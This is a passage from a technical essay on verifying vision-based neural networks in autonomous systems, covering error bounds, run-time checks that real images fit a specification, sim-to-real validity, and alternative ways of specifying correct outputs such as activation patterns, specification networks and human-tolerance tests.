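However, the result applies only to one combination of network, controller and vehicle. If an engineer changes the 0.74 in the steering law, the proof about the path no longer applies, and the verifier has to analyse the network again with the new controller. An error bound for the network would remain valid, so the engineer would only have to repeat the much simpler calculation with the steering law. A bound also helps to locate the fault when direct verification finds a collision, since the network could have misjudged the distance or the car could have been going too fast to stop even with a perfect estimate.

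For a small network in a fixed vehicle, direct verification avoids unnecessary restrictions. A tolerance is more useful when several vehicles share a network, or when separate teams develop the perception software and the controller and need to agree on how much error each must allow for.

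## Checking that real images fit the specification

A proof about a vision network applies to a real camera only if the specification describes both the world and the camera correctly. Before deployment, engineers can test the description by taking images from known positions. Once the network is in use, nobody knows the true position, and a program checking the description must usually rely on the images alone.

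### Three questions about an image

Suppose a camera takes an image x when the world is in state s. We can ask three separate questions:

- Is s in S? This includes everything the specification holds fixed, such as the width of the road.
- Is x in g(s)? In other words, does the observation process allow the image that the real sensor produced in this state?
- Is x in the target input space? It is if any state in S could have produced it.

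If s is in S and x is in g(s), then x is in the target input space and the proven error bound holds. So if an image is outside the target input space, the state is outside S or g is wrong, but this check doesn't show which. Finding an image inside the space doesn't confirm that the state is in S or that g is right, because a different state might produce the same image.

In the cart example, the specification covers positions from 0 to 10 and readings from −0.5 to 10.5. It guarantees that the network, which returns 1.1 times the reading, is never off by more than 1.55 metres.

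| Situation | Position | Reading | Position in S? | Reading within 0.5 m of position? | Reading in target input space? | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as specified | 9.5 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.50 |
| Faulty sensor reads 1 metre too high | 9.5 | 10.5 | Yes | No | Yes | 2.05 |
| Cart has rolled past the end of the track | 10.9 | 10.4 | No | Yes | Yes | 0.54 |
| Cart has rolled further | 11 | 11.2 | No | Yes | No | 1.32 |

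The faulty sensor's reading of 10.5 looks normal, but the error is half a metre larger than the proof allows. The reading of 10.4 also looks normal, although the cart has left the track. The estimate happens to be fairly accurate there, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

The road camera has the same problem when its height and the road's dimensions grow by the same factor. To find out whether the state is in S, engineers need other information, such as a measurement of the camera's height or a survey of road widths. To check g, they have to take images in known states and compare them with the images g allows.

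### Checking an image against the stored boxes

While the network is running, a program can try to check whether each new image belongs to the target input space. Yang and Rinard call images outside this space illegal inputs. Their detector compares each new image with the bounding boxes that Tiler stored during verification. It accepts the image if it lies in at least one box and otherwise flags it as having no guarantee.

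The road camera has 960,000 boxes, and searching all of them took an average of 1.04 seconds per image. Using the network's output makes the search faster. Tiler has already proved that if a tile's box contains the image, the network's output is within the global error bound of the true values in that tile. The search can therefore skip every tile whose true values differ from the output by more than that bound.

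Suppose the network returns an offset of 10 units and an angle of 0 degrees. With bounds of 12.66 units and 7.13 degrees, only tiles with offsets between −2.66 and 22.66 and angles between −7.13 and 7.13 can contain the image. That leaves about 36,000 tiles, or one in 27. The guided search took 0.04 seconds per image, 26 times faster than the full search, and always gives the same answer.

Yang and Rinard tested the detector on 500 images of each of three kinds:

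- legal images from the simulated road camera
- legal images with random noise added separately to each pixel
- images of a new scene with a wider road and a double centreline

The detector accepted all the legal images and flagged all 1,000 others. A correctly working program had to accept the legal images, because the boxes contain every legal image by construction. The flagged images are better evidence that the method is useful, but both kinds were easy to recognise.

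The noisy images were easy to detect because the upper half of every legal image is a black sky with pixel values of exactly 0. Each box allows only 0 for those 512 pixels, so changing a single one puts an image outside every box. A real camera records slight noise even in a dark sky, so the detector would flag nearly every photograph until an engineer added noise to g. The boxes would then be wider and accept more illegal images.

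The new scene was easy to detect because a second centreline changes many pixels by a large amount, but a smaller change can go unnoticed. For example, if the camera is in the middle of a tile 0.1 units wide, the tile's box also contains the image of a road whose centreline is 0.1 units (5 millimetres) wider than specified. The error bound still holds for that image, because Tiler bounded the network's output for every image in the box and the camera's true position is in that tile.

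An accepted image is more dangerous when the true state is outside every tile whose box contains the image. In the LiDAR example, the box for a square sign between 56 and 58 units away can contain the measurements of a circular sign. By the same geometry, it can contain those of an eight-sided stop sign 10 units across. The detector would accept the stop sign, and the network would have to classify it as a square, a triangle or a circle.

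Larger tiles loosen the error bound, and their larger boxes also make the detector less strict. Adding state variables makes the detector slower. If the specification included 100 intervals of camera height, there would be 96 million boxes. The network doesn't output the height, so the detector couldn't use the network's output to narrow the search over height, and each image would take about 4 seconds instead of 0.04. A car that updates its braking 20 times a second has only 0.05 seconds per image.

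### Estimating whether a new environment fits

An engineer who can measure the true state can check the network's estimates against it instead of comparing images. A test drive would then reveal the larger road that no image check can detect, because the network's errors would be larger than usual. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) base a method on such measurements in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*. They build a model of the perception errors in one environment, prove that a system is likely to succeed under that model, and then estimate whether the errors in a new environment fit it. Here, an environment means everything that affects the image other than the state, such as the lighting.

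To build the model, they divide the state space into cells and record many estimates in each. Suppose that in one cell, 20 of 100 estimates are between 0.1 and 0.2 too high. The true probability of such an error is probably not exactly 20%, so the model uses a range. A 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 29%. Their intervals are somewhat wider because each cell has an interval for each of several sizes of error, and all of them need to contain the true probabilities at once.

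The result is an interval Markov decision process, which models how the system moves from cell to cell and sets an upper and a lower limit on each probability. A program called a model checker then finds the probabilities within these limits that make success least likely.

In the new environment, they collect estimates along with the true states. For each cell, they work out which error probabilities are plausible given this data and draw many random samples of them. The cell's conformance is the share of samples that fall inside the model's limits, so if 800 of 1,000 do, it is 80%.

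The method therefore uses three probabilities:

- 1 − β is the lowest chance that a run succeeds in any system the model includes.
- 1 − α is the confidence that the model includes the system in its original environment.
- 1 − γ is the probability, given the new data, that the model includes the system in the new environment.

Suppose they are 90%, 95% and 80%. In the original environment, we can be 95% confident that at least 90% of runs succeed. In the new one, there is an 80% probability that at least 90% of runs succeed. The 80% describes our uncertainty about whether the new environment fits, and the 90% describes how often a run would succeed if it does. A single run in the new environment therefore has at least a 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% chance of succeeding.

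Choosing a higher confidence 1 − α widens all the intervals. A new environment is then more likely to fit, but the model also includes worse systems, so the guaranteed chance of success falls.

### Results in two simulated tasks

In the first task, an agent has to come within 2 units of a waypoint in at most 100 steps without hitting barricades 2 units beyond it. The task has no images, so random noise added to the waypoint's position stands in for perception errors. Peper and colleagues divided the space into 576 cells and recorded 200 estimates in each. With α at 5%, the guaranteed chance of success ranged from 69% for the farthest of ten starting positions to 84% for the nearest.

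They then collected new data in the original environment and in ten others where the estimates were consistently shifted.

| Environment | Number of datasets | Size of shift | Runs that succeeded | Conformance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 0 | 100% | 65% to 78% |
| Shifted | 10 | 2.45 to 3.00 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0% |

The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the shifts tested were large enough to make the agent fail about half the time or more. Peper and colleagues left out shifts between 0 and 2.45 because they couldn't determine whether those environments were really outside the model. An engineer would often face environments like these, which have changed a little but in which the system still mostly works.

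The second task is Mountain Car, the hill-climbing task. This time a neural network estimates the car's position from simulated images with added noise. The model has 1,008 cells, with 100 images for each. Peper and colleagues report a guaranteed chance of 99.91% that the car reaches the goal from two starting states. In one, the car is 0.25 units from the goal and moving at its top speed of 0.07 units per step, so it needs about four steps. In the other, it needs about three. These results give little evidence about the harder part of the task, in which the car has to build up speed.

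They also measured conformance for Mountain Car using 50 more runs, but with the same amount of image noise as before. The results for changed environments all come from the task without images.

### What the conformance score leaves out

The reported conformance is the median over all cells. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with few new data points score low even if nothing has changed. But a median can hide a local problem. If low sun blinded the camera in a quarter of all positions, the median could stay high even though conformance in those positions was zero.

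The median also isn't the probability that the whole environment fits, because that requires every cell to fit at once and the method estimates each cell separately. If 100 independent cells each had a conformance of 78%, the probability that all of them fit would be 0.78¹⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 billion. The score is better read as a measure of how similar two environments are, and it can't directly replace 1 − γ in the guarantee.

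There is a similar problem with 1 − α. The algorithm allows for the number of possible errors within a cell but not for the number of cells, so the confidence that every interval is right may be well below 95%.

Even so, engineers can use the score as a warning that a proof no longer applies, and it responds to changes in the errors, whatever caused them. Its main drawback is that it requires the true state for every new estimate. The true state is easy to get in a simulator, but on a road it requires a second, more accurate way to measure the car's position.

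### A run-time check on a real robot

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tests a run-time check on real cameras. A technician remotely steers a two-armed robot that plugs in cables in a data centre. A world model trained only on successful runs predicts what the gripper cameras will record next and how uncertain each prediction is. High uncertainty suggests that the robot is in a situation unlike those in the training data.

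They used 83 successful runs to develop the model and split 14 others between setting an alarm threshold and testing it. They also tested it on 9 failed runs, in most of which the robot dropped a cable. Averaged over 32 ways of splitting those 14 runs, the check detected 95.1% of the failures and raised a false alarm in 12.1% of the successful runs.

The threshold was supposed to keep false alarms at or below 15%. The average met this target, but the results varied widely between splits because each test used only seven successful runs. Ward and colleagues note that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold if the environment changes, the hardware wears or the sensors drift. The check may raise an alarm after a harmless change, such as a new background colour.

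Unlike the box detector, this check uses a sequence of images and actions. In a simulated task where an agent pushes a T-shaped block, the uncertainty generally rose when the researchers reduced the block's friction, which isn't visible in a single image but affects how the block moves. But the check has no connection to S or to an error bound, so the absence of an alarm doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy.

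### Do failures found in a model happen in reality?

Akinwande and colleagues cite this robot study for the claim that failures found in world models also occur in real systems, but the study doesn't test that claim. Ward and colleagues used a world model to recognise failures in recordings of a robot, rather than finding failures inside the model and then looking for them in reality.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) did make this comparison. The researchers used a video model to look for unsafe behaviour by a robot at a table. In one generated scene, the instruction was to grab a red block quickly, and the robot's gripper touched a person's hand. When the researchers rebuilt the scenarios with real props, they observed the unsafe behaviours that the video model had predicted.

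*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) compares a conventional simulator with a test track. The researchers chose two scenarios in which a self-driving car had failed in simulation and ran them eight times on the track. The car violated the safety requirement in five of the eight runs and collided in one of them. It never violated the requirement in the scenarios that simulation had classed as clearly safe.

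The distances matched less well than the outcomes. In one scenario that was safe in simulation, the car's minimum distance was 5.85 metres in the simulator but 1.94 metres on the track. In another, it ranged from 3 to 14 metres across runs on the track. If someone had proved that the car always stays at least 5 metres away in the simulator, that guarantee would not have held on the track, even though the simulator was good at finding dangerous scenarios.

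*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang et al., 2026) tests how accurately seven world models reproduce the failures of robot control programs. It includes 400 runs of a real humanoid robot that sweeps up trash and collects clothes, and thousands of runs in conventional simulators. In one of those simulators, the world models' predictions of how often the robot would fail through bad planning or clumsy execution were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Even the world model that best predicted the control programs' success rates was poor at predicting where in the task each would fail.

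They also looked for pairs of similar scenes between which the success rate dropped sharply, for example because an object had moved. In 95.2% of these comparisons in the same simulator, the world models underestimated the drop. An engineer who used such a model to choose S might therefore include positions where the real system fails. These figures come from large video models of robots handling objects, so they may not apply to the small generators that verifiers use for roads and runways.

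### Why a recurring failure doesn't validate a proof

Let r(s) be the set of images the real camera can take in state s. A proof based on g is certain to apply to the real camera if

r(s) ⊆ g(s) for every s ∈ S,

and if the real state stays in S. A failure that recurs in reality shows only that the model was realistic enough in one situation.

Suppose a generator draws a road perfectly in sunshine but can't draw rain. Every failure a verifier finds with it will also happen on a real sunny road, but a proof based on it doesn't cover rain. Another generator might draw every image the camera can take, along with many the camera can't. Most of the failures found with it might never happen in reality, but a proof based on it would be valid for the real camera. In general, failures found with a generator usually happen in reality too if it draws few unrealistic images, and a proof applies to the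 real camera if the generator can draw every realistic image.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025) lists the effect of simulation fidelity on safety claims among the open questions in testing self-driving cars. It gives an example of formal reasoning about how simulated and real test results correspond, and describes this example as a first step.

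A more direct test would be to take photographs from measured positions and compare the network's errors with the proven bound. If the measurements are accurate, a single error above the bound would show that at least one real image doesn't fit the specification. If the error stayed within the bound on all of 3,000 independent photographs, we could be 95% confident that it exceeds the bound on fewer than 0.1% of images taken under the same conditions. Photographs from one sunny afternoon wouldn't be evidence about images taken in rain, and 3,000 consecutive video frames would provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent photographs because neighbouring frames are almost identical.

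None of these studies made that comparison. The recall measure for the taxiing aircraft came closest, but it used simulated images. Akinwande and colleagues suggest training world models on real camera images next, to see whether the models reproduce real images as accurately as simulated ones.

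## Other ways to specify a correct output

Suppose a network has to recognise stop signs in a car's camera images. An engineer could specify the correct output with world states by listing the sign's distance, angle and lighting and modelling the camera. But real stop signs can also have stickers, dents or snow on them, or a branch in front. Nobody has a short list of variables that covers all of this, or a renderer that draws it reliably.

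Other kinds of specification don't use world states or observation processes, so they need another source for the correct answer and another way to define which images they cover.

| Specification | What decides that an image shows a stop sign | Images covered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled pictures | A person's label | Pictures almost identical to a labelled one | Nearly all new pictures fall outside |
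| Activation patterns | Labels, combined with the network's own neurons | Images that put certain neurons in the same state as most training stop signs do | Unusual stop signs may not fit the pattern, and other objects may |
| Attached detector | A small network that reads the main network's late layers | Images that the detector accepts | It can only use what the main network has kept |
| Specification network | A separate network that reads the pixels | Images that this network accepts | Both networks may miss the same signs |
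| Human tolerance | A person's label on the original photograph | Altered photographs that people can still recognise | It limits average accuracy, not individual errors |

### Labelled pictures and their neighbourhoods

The usual approach is to prove local robustness around labelled pictures. A person supplies the correct labels directly, so the specification is seldom wrong about the pictures it covers. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* mainly criticises this approach for covering almost no pictures beyond those very close to the labelled ones.

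The paper measures this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The 2021 verification contest allowed changes of at most 5% of the brightness range. For every digit, even the two most similar images differed by well over 5% in some pixel. Boxes of the 5% size around the training images contained none of the test images.

Larger boxes don't solve the problem. In one example, a training image of a 1 was closer to an altered image that the network misread as an 8 than to a genuine test image of a 1. Any box around the training image large enough to contain the test image would also contain the misread one, so the proof would fail.

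If the car moved slightly, a new photograph of the same stop sign would fall outside such a box, because a pixel at the sign's edge can change from bright sky to dark red.

### Patterns of neuron activation

The paper proposes comparing images by which neurons they switch on, instead of by closeness in pixels. A neuron in a ReLU network is on if its output is positive and off otherwise. The method counts how many training images of a class switch each neuron on. The pattern for that class requires a neuron to be on if at least a share δ of the images switch it on, and off if at most a share of 1 − δ do. All other neurons may be in either state.

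Suppose the training set contains 1,000 stop signs and δ is 0.99. A neuron that 995 of them switch on has to be on, and one that only 4 switch on has to be off. A neuron that 600 switch on is free. A verifier then tries to prove that

f(x) = "stop sign" for every x that follows the pattern.

This statement has no central image and no radius, so it can cover images that differ greatly in their pixels. Lowering δ adds neurons to the pattern, which makes the proof easier but excludes more images. The table shows this for the digit 1, which has 1,135 test images.

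| δ | Test images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Test images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 (99%) | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 (84%) | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 (40%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 (11%) | 0 |

With δ at 1, the researchers could construct inputs that follow the patterns of any two digits at once, so at most one of the ten patterns could guarantee its digit. With δ at 0.99, they proved that no input can follow two patterns and that the network returns 1 for every input that follows the pattern for 1. At this δ, the pattern for 1 matched 84% of its test images, which is the paper's headline figure, and the patterns for the other digits matched between 71% and 82% of theirs.

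On CIFAR-10, they combined patterns with boxes. They took seven images that were each known to have misclassified inputs within a small box around them. With boxes ten times as wide and δ set to 0.9, they verified three of the seven, although they ruled out only one wrong class for each image.

In *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) enlarge the patterns' coverage by removing neurons as long as the proof still works. They tested this on one type of encounter in ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system. Boxes around three examples covered 4% of the situations that call for a weak left turn. A pattern learned from the same three examples covered 11%, a pattern learned from all such situations covered 26%, and removing unnecessary neurons raised this to 32%. That left about two thirds of the region uncovered, on a far simpler task than vision. For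 VGG-19, a large image network, they could estimate patterns but not verify them.

An activation pattern is also a weaker definition of a stop sign than it may seem, because the network under test helps to define it. If the network mistakes a red advertisement for a stop sign, the advertisement may follow the pattern, and the proof then guarantees the wrong answer. If snow on a real sign keeps the right neurons from switching on, the proof doesn't cover that sign. In the digit experiments, with δ at 0.99, four test images with other labels followed the pattern for 2. A proof for that pattern would guarantee that the network misreads all four, unless their labels are wrong. Some labels are doubtful. For example, the paper shows an image labelled 7 that follows the verified pattern for 1, and a person could read it as a 1.

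*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that separates what a network predicts from whether the prediction is right. It learns rules about the neurons in one layer, which are used to predict either "the network returns 2" or "the network returns 2 and the label is 2". In one example, all 917 training images that satisfied a rule of the second kind were correctly recognised 2s. On new images, only 94.7% of those that satisfied the rule were correctly recognised 2s, and the rule covered 18% of all correctly recognised 2s.

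The tool can also pass a rule to a solver, which can prove what the network outputs but not that the output is correct. If the proof fails for the whole region the rule describes, the tool limits the layer's neurons to the values from a single example. If that fails too, it also fixes the pixels. This last proof always succeeds because it covers only one image, for which the network already gives that output. Users therefore have to check how large a region a successful proof covers.

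Patterns of this kind are also specific to one network, and retraining changes what its neurons respond to. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) avoids this by deriving specifications from conventional algorithms for the same task, so they can apply to other neural networks. This works for tasks such as controlling network traffic, where good conventional algorithms exist, but vision tasks rarely have one that engineers would trust as a reference.

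### A detector attached to the network

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) wanted to prove statements like "if the road bends to the right, the network never steers to the far left". The network, developed by Audi, takes camera images and outputs the next point the car should drive to. The researchers trained a small detector on labelled pictures to recognise such bends.

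The detector takes as input the neurons in one of the main network's late layers instead of the image. The verifier searches for values of these neurons that make the detector return "yes" and the main network return a dangerous output. If no such values exist, the property holds for every image the detector accepts. The verifier doesn't have to analyse the earlier layers, which makes the method feasible for a network with millions of neurons.

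Cheng and colleagues restrict the search to the ranges of late-neuron values that occur in the training data, because many values outside them are never produced by a real image. If a neuron's value stayed between −0.1 and 0.6 in training, the proof covers only that range, and a program in the car has to raise a warning when a new image produces a value outside it. Ranges alone were often too loose, so in some cases the researchers also recorded how much the values of neighbouring neurons differ.

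With data from one section of the German A9 motorway, they proved that the network never steers to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never steers straight ahead in such a bend, and they suspect that the network itself is the reason.

These proofs assume that the detector is always right. For the case where it isn't, Cheng and colleagues define γ as the probability that an image has the property but the detector misses it. The guarantee then holds with probability 1 − γ, as long as the main network behaves safely on any training images that the detector misses. If the property is rare, this probability can be high even when the detector misses many of the images that have it. For example, if 1 image in 100 shows a stop sign and the detector misses one sign in ten, γ is 0.1%. The guarantee holds with probability 99.9%, but the proof doesn't cover the missed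 signs.

The signs the detector misses are also likely to be the ones that matter. If a branch hides part of a sign and the main network's early layers fail to pick it up, the network's late layers may contain no trace of it. The detector then returns "no", and the proof leaves out the image on which the car fails to brake. Cheng and colleagues had an extreme version of this problem when they tried to detect vehicles in neighbouring lanes. Their detector did little better than chance, probably because the network discards information it doesn't need for steering.

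### A second network as the specification

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a separate network that reads the image itself. Their main illustration is a car that has to slow down for stop signs. If f is the network that controls the car and g is a network trained to recognise stop signs, the requirement is

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate".

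Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. A verifier can treat f and g as one large network and search for an image that violates the requirement. They did this with only small changes to Marabou, an existing verifier.

Their experiments used German traffic signs and MNIST digits. They required f to assign an image to a certain sign or digit class whenever g recognised that sign or digit. They used the first ten of the 43 types of sign, which in the dataset's usual numbering are speed limits and a no-overtaking sign, so stop signs were probably not included. The images were 16 by 16 pixels, f had three hidden layers of 12 neurons, and g had three hidden layers of 5.

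The verifier proved the requirement for every traffic-sign network. For the digits it found a violation in every case except one, where it ran out of time. Xie and colleagues think the traffic-sign networks passed because of the low resolution. They may also have passed because the specification networks recognised few images. If g returned "no" for everything, any f would pass. The paper gives no accuracy figures for the specification networks, so we can't tell how many real signs the proofs cover.

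Specification networks can also limit which inputs a property must hold for. An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input, and it usually does this badly for inputs unlike its training data. Xie and colleagues required a property to hold only for images that an autoencoder could reproduce closely. On MNIST, this condition replaced counterexamples that looked like random noise with ones that, in the examples they show, resemble digits and are more useful to an engineer. But an autoencoder not trained on snowy stop signs may reproduce them badly, and the proof would then not cover them.

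### When both networks make the same mistake

A learned specification can share the errors of the network it is meant to check. Suppose 1,000 images show stop signs, and the controller and the specification network each miss 50 of them. If their errors are unrelated, they will share only two or three misses, and the controller's other 47 or so will violate the requirement. If both miss the same 50, none of the controller's misses violates the requirement, and a proof could succeed even though the car drives past one stop sign in twenty.

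Mistakes in the other direction are less dangerous. If the specification network misclassifies a red balloon as a stop sign, the specification requires the car to brake for it, and a good controller may fail verification. An engineer could tune the specification network to return "yes" for ambiguous images, just as one can overestimate a sensor's error. But a specification network that accepts too many images would require the car to brake on an empty road.

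Xie and colleagues say that training the specification network on a different dataset is crucial for avoiding shared mistakes, and they also recommend a different architecture and different training settings. They suggest that researchers could publish specification networks, and that regulators or testing organisations could supply them as references.

They did not measure how well these remedies work. In the digit experiment, both networks had three hidden layers of 10 neurons, so their architectures hardly differed. Separate data helps only if it contains what the first dataset lacks. If neither dataset includes snowy signs, two networks with quite different architectures may both miss them. A regulator's network could at least be tested much more than one a manufacturer trains for a single product, but an error in it would affect every manufacturer that relies on it.

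*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) takes its specifications from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. CLIP can estimate how strongly an image fits a concept such as "wheels" or "ears" without any new labels. One of the paper's rules requires that when a classifier returns "truck", the image fits "wheels" better than "ears". Similarly, an engineer might require that when a classifier returns "stop sign", the image fits "octagon" better than "triangle".

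CLIP's training data is largely independent of the classifier's, but a proof covering both the classifier and CLIP's image network would be too large. Mangal and colleagues instead learn a simple map from the classifier's internal features to CLIP's feature space and measure the concepts there. This makes verification practical but gives up much of the independence. If the classifier's features don't distinguish octagons from triangles, no map from those features can restore the difference, which is the same weakness an attached detector has.

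### What people can still recognise

In *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022) base their requirements on human vision. They alter labelled photographs, for example by adding frost, blur or noise. If the alteration doesn't affect people's ability to recognise an object, it shouldn't affect the network's either.

To measure how much alteration people tolerate, an experiment showed about 2,000 participants images for a fifth of a second each and asked whether there was a car. It covered eight kinds of alteration, each measured on a scale from 0 (no visible loss of quality) to 1. With frost, people's accuracy did not drop for values up to 0.84. A network must therefore be at least as accurate on photographs with frost of up to 0.84 as on the originals. A second version of the requirement compares the network's answers before and after the change, so it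 needs no labels.

These ranges are much wider than the pixel changes in most robustness proofs. Hu and colleagues did not use a verifier; they checked the requirements on random samples of altered images. None of the 13 networks they tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although some came close. One widely used network, ResNet-50, recognised 99.5% of the original images correctly and 99.1% of those with added noise.

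The requirement compares averages, so a network can meet it and still miss signs that any driver would recognise. In one of the paper's illustrations, a network passes despite getting only a third of the original images and a third of the altered images right. For stop signs, an engineer would also need to set a minimum accuracy on the originals.

The human data has to match the task too. On the small, blurry pictures of CIFAR-10, the limit for frost fell from 0.84 to 0.61, so limits for cars in one set of photographs don't carry over to stop signs in another. A driver can also look at a sign for several seconds and may then tolerate more frost than people did in the experiment, so a requirement based on the experiment could be too lenient. Altering a photograph in these ways also leaves out changes to the scene, such as moving the sign or putting a van in front of it.

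### The case for learned specifications

Geng and colleagues argue that if people can't write down a definition of a task, they have to learn the specification as well as the network. On this view, a box around a labelled picture is also a learned specification, but it barely generalises beyond its examples.

For some categories, human judgement may be the only workable way to specify the correct output. A road camera's true offset exists whether or not anyone looks at the picture, but no comparable physical quantity makes a handwritten digit a 1 or a 7. The correct label depends on how people read the digit, so human judgement defines the truth rather than approximating it. A list of pen positions would describe the strokes but would not determine which digit they form.

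Regulations fix a stop sign's shape and colours, and an engineer can model distance and angle much as Yang and Rinard did for their LiDAR signs. Stickers and snow are harder to describe with equations, so an engineer could instead use tests of human tolerance or a specification network, though the guarantee would be weaker. Even a specification network that misses some signs can find real failures of the controller, and a person can check each one by looking at the image.

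Recent work on testing still depends on people for this. *RBT4DNN* (2025) uses an image generator to produce test images that match stated requirements. The method is meant for tasks that have no precise specification to check the images against, so several of its researchers independently inspected random samples. A similar check for stop signs would show how often the generator leaves out the sign or draws the wrong one, but not whether it can draw every sign a car will encounter.

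*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes combining learned components with explicit descriptions of the world. The paper is a research agenda, and the approach is untested. It notes that tests that activate more of a network's neurons don't necessarily find more faults. It recommends instead measuring which objects, relations and changes of state the tests have included, and recording the conditions behind each failure. For the stop sign, a record might read "low sun, sign half hidden by a parked van". An engineer could then add the sun's height and the van's position to the state space, so that a specification based on world states could cover part of the problem.
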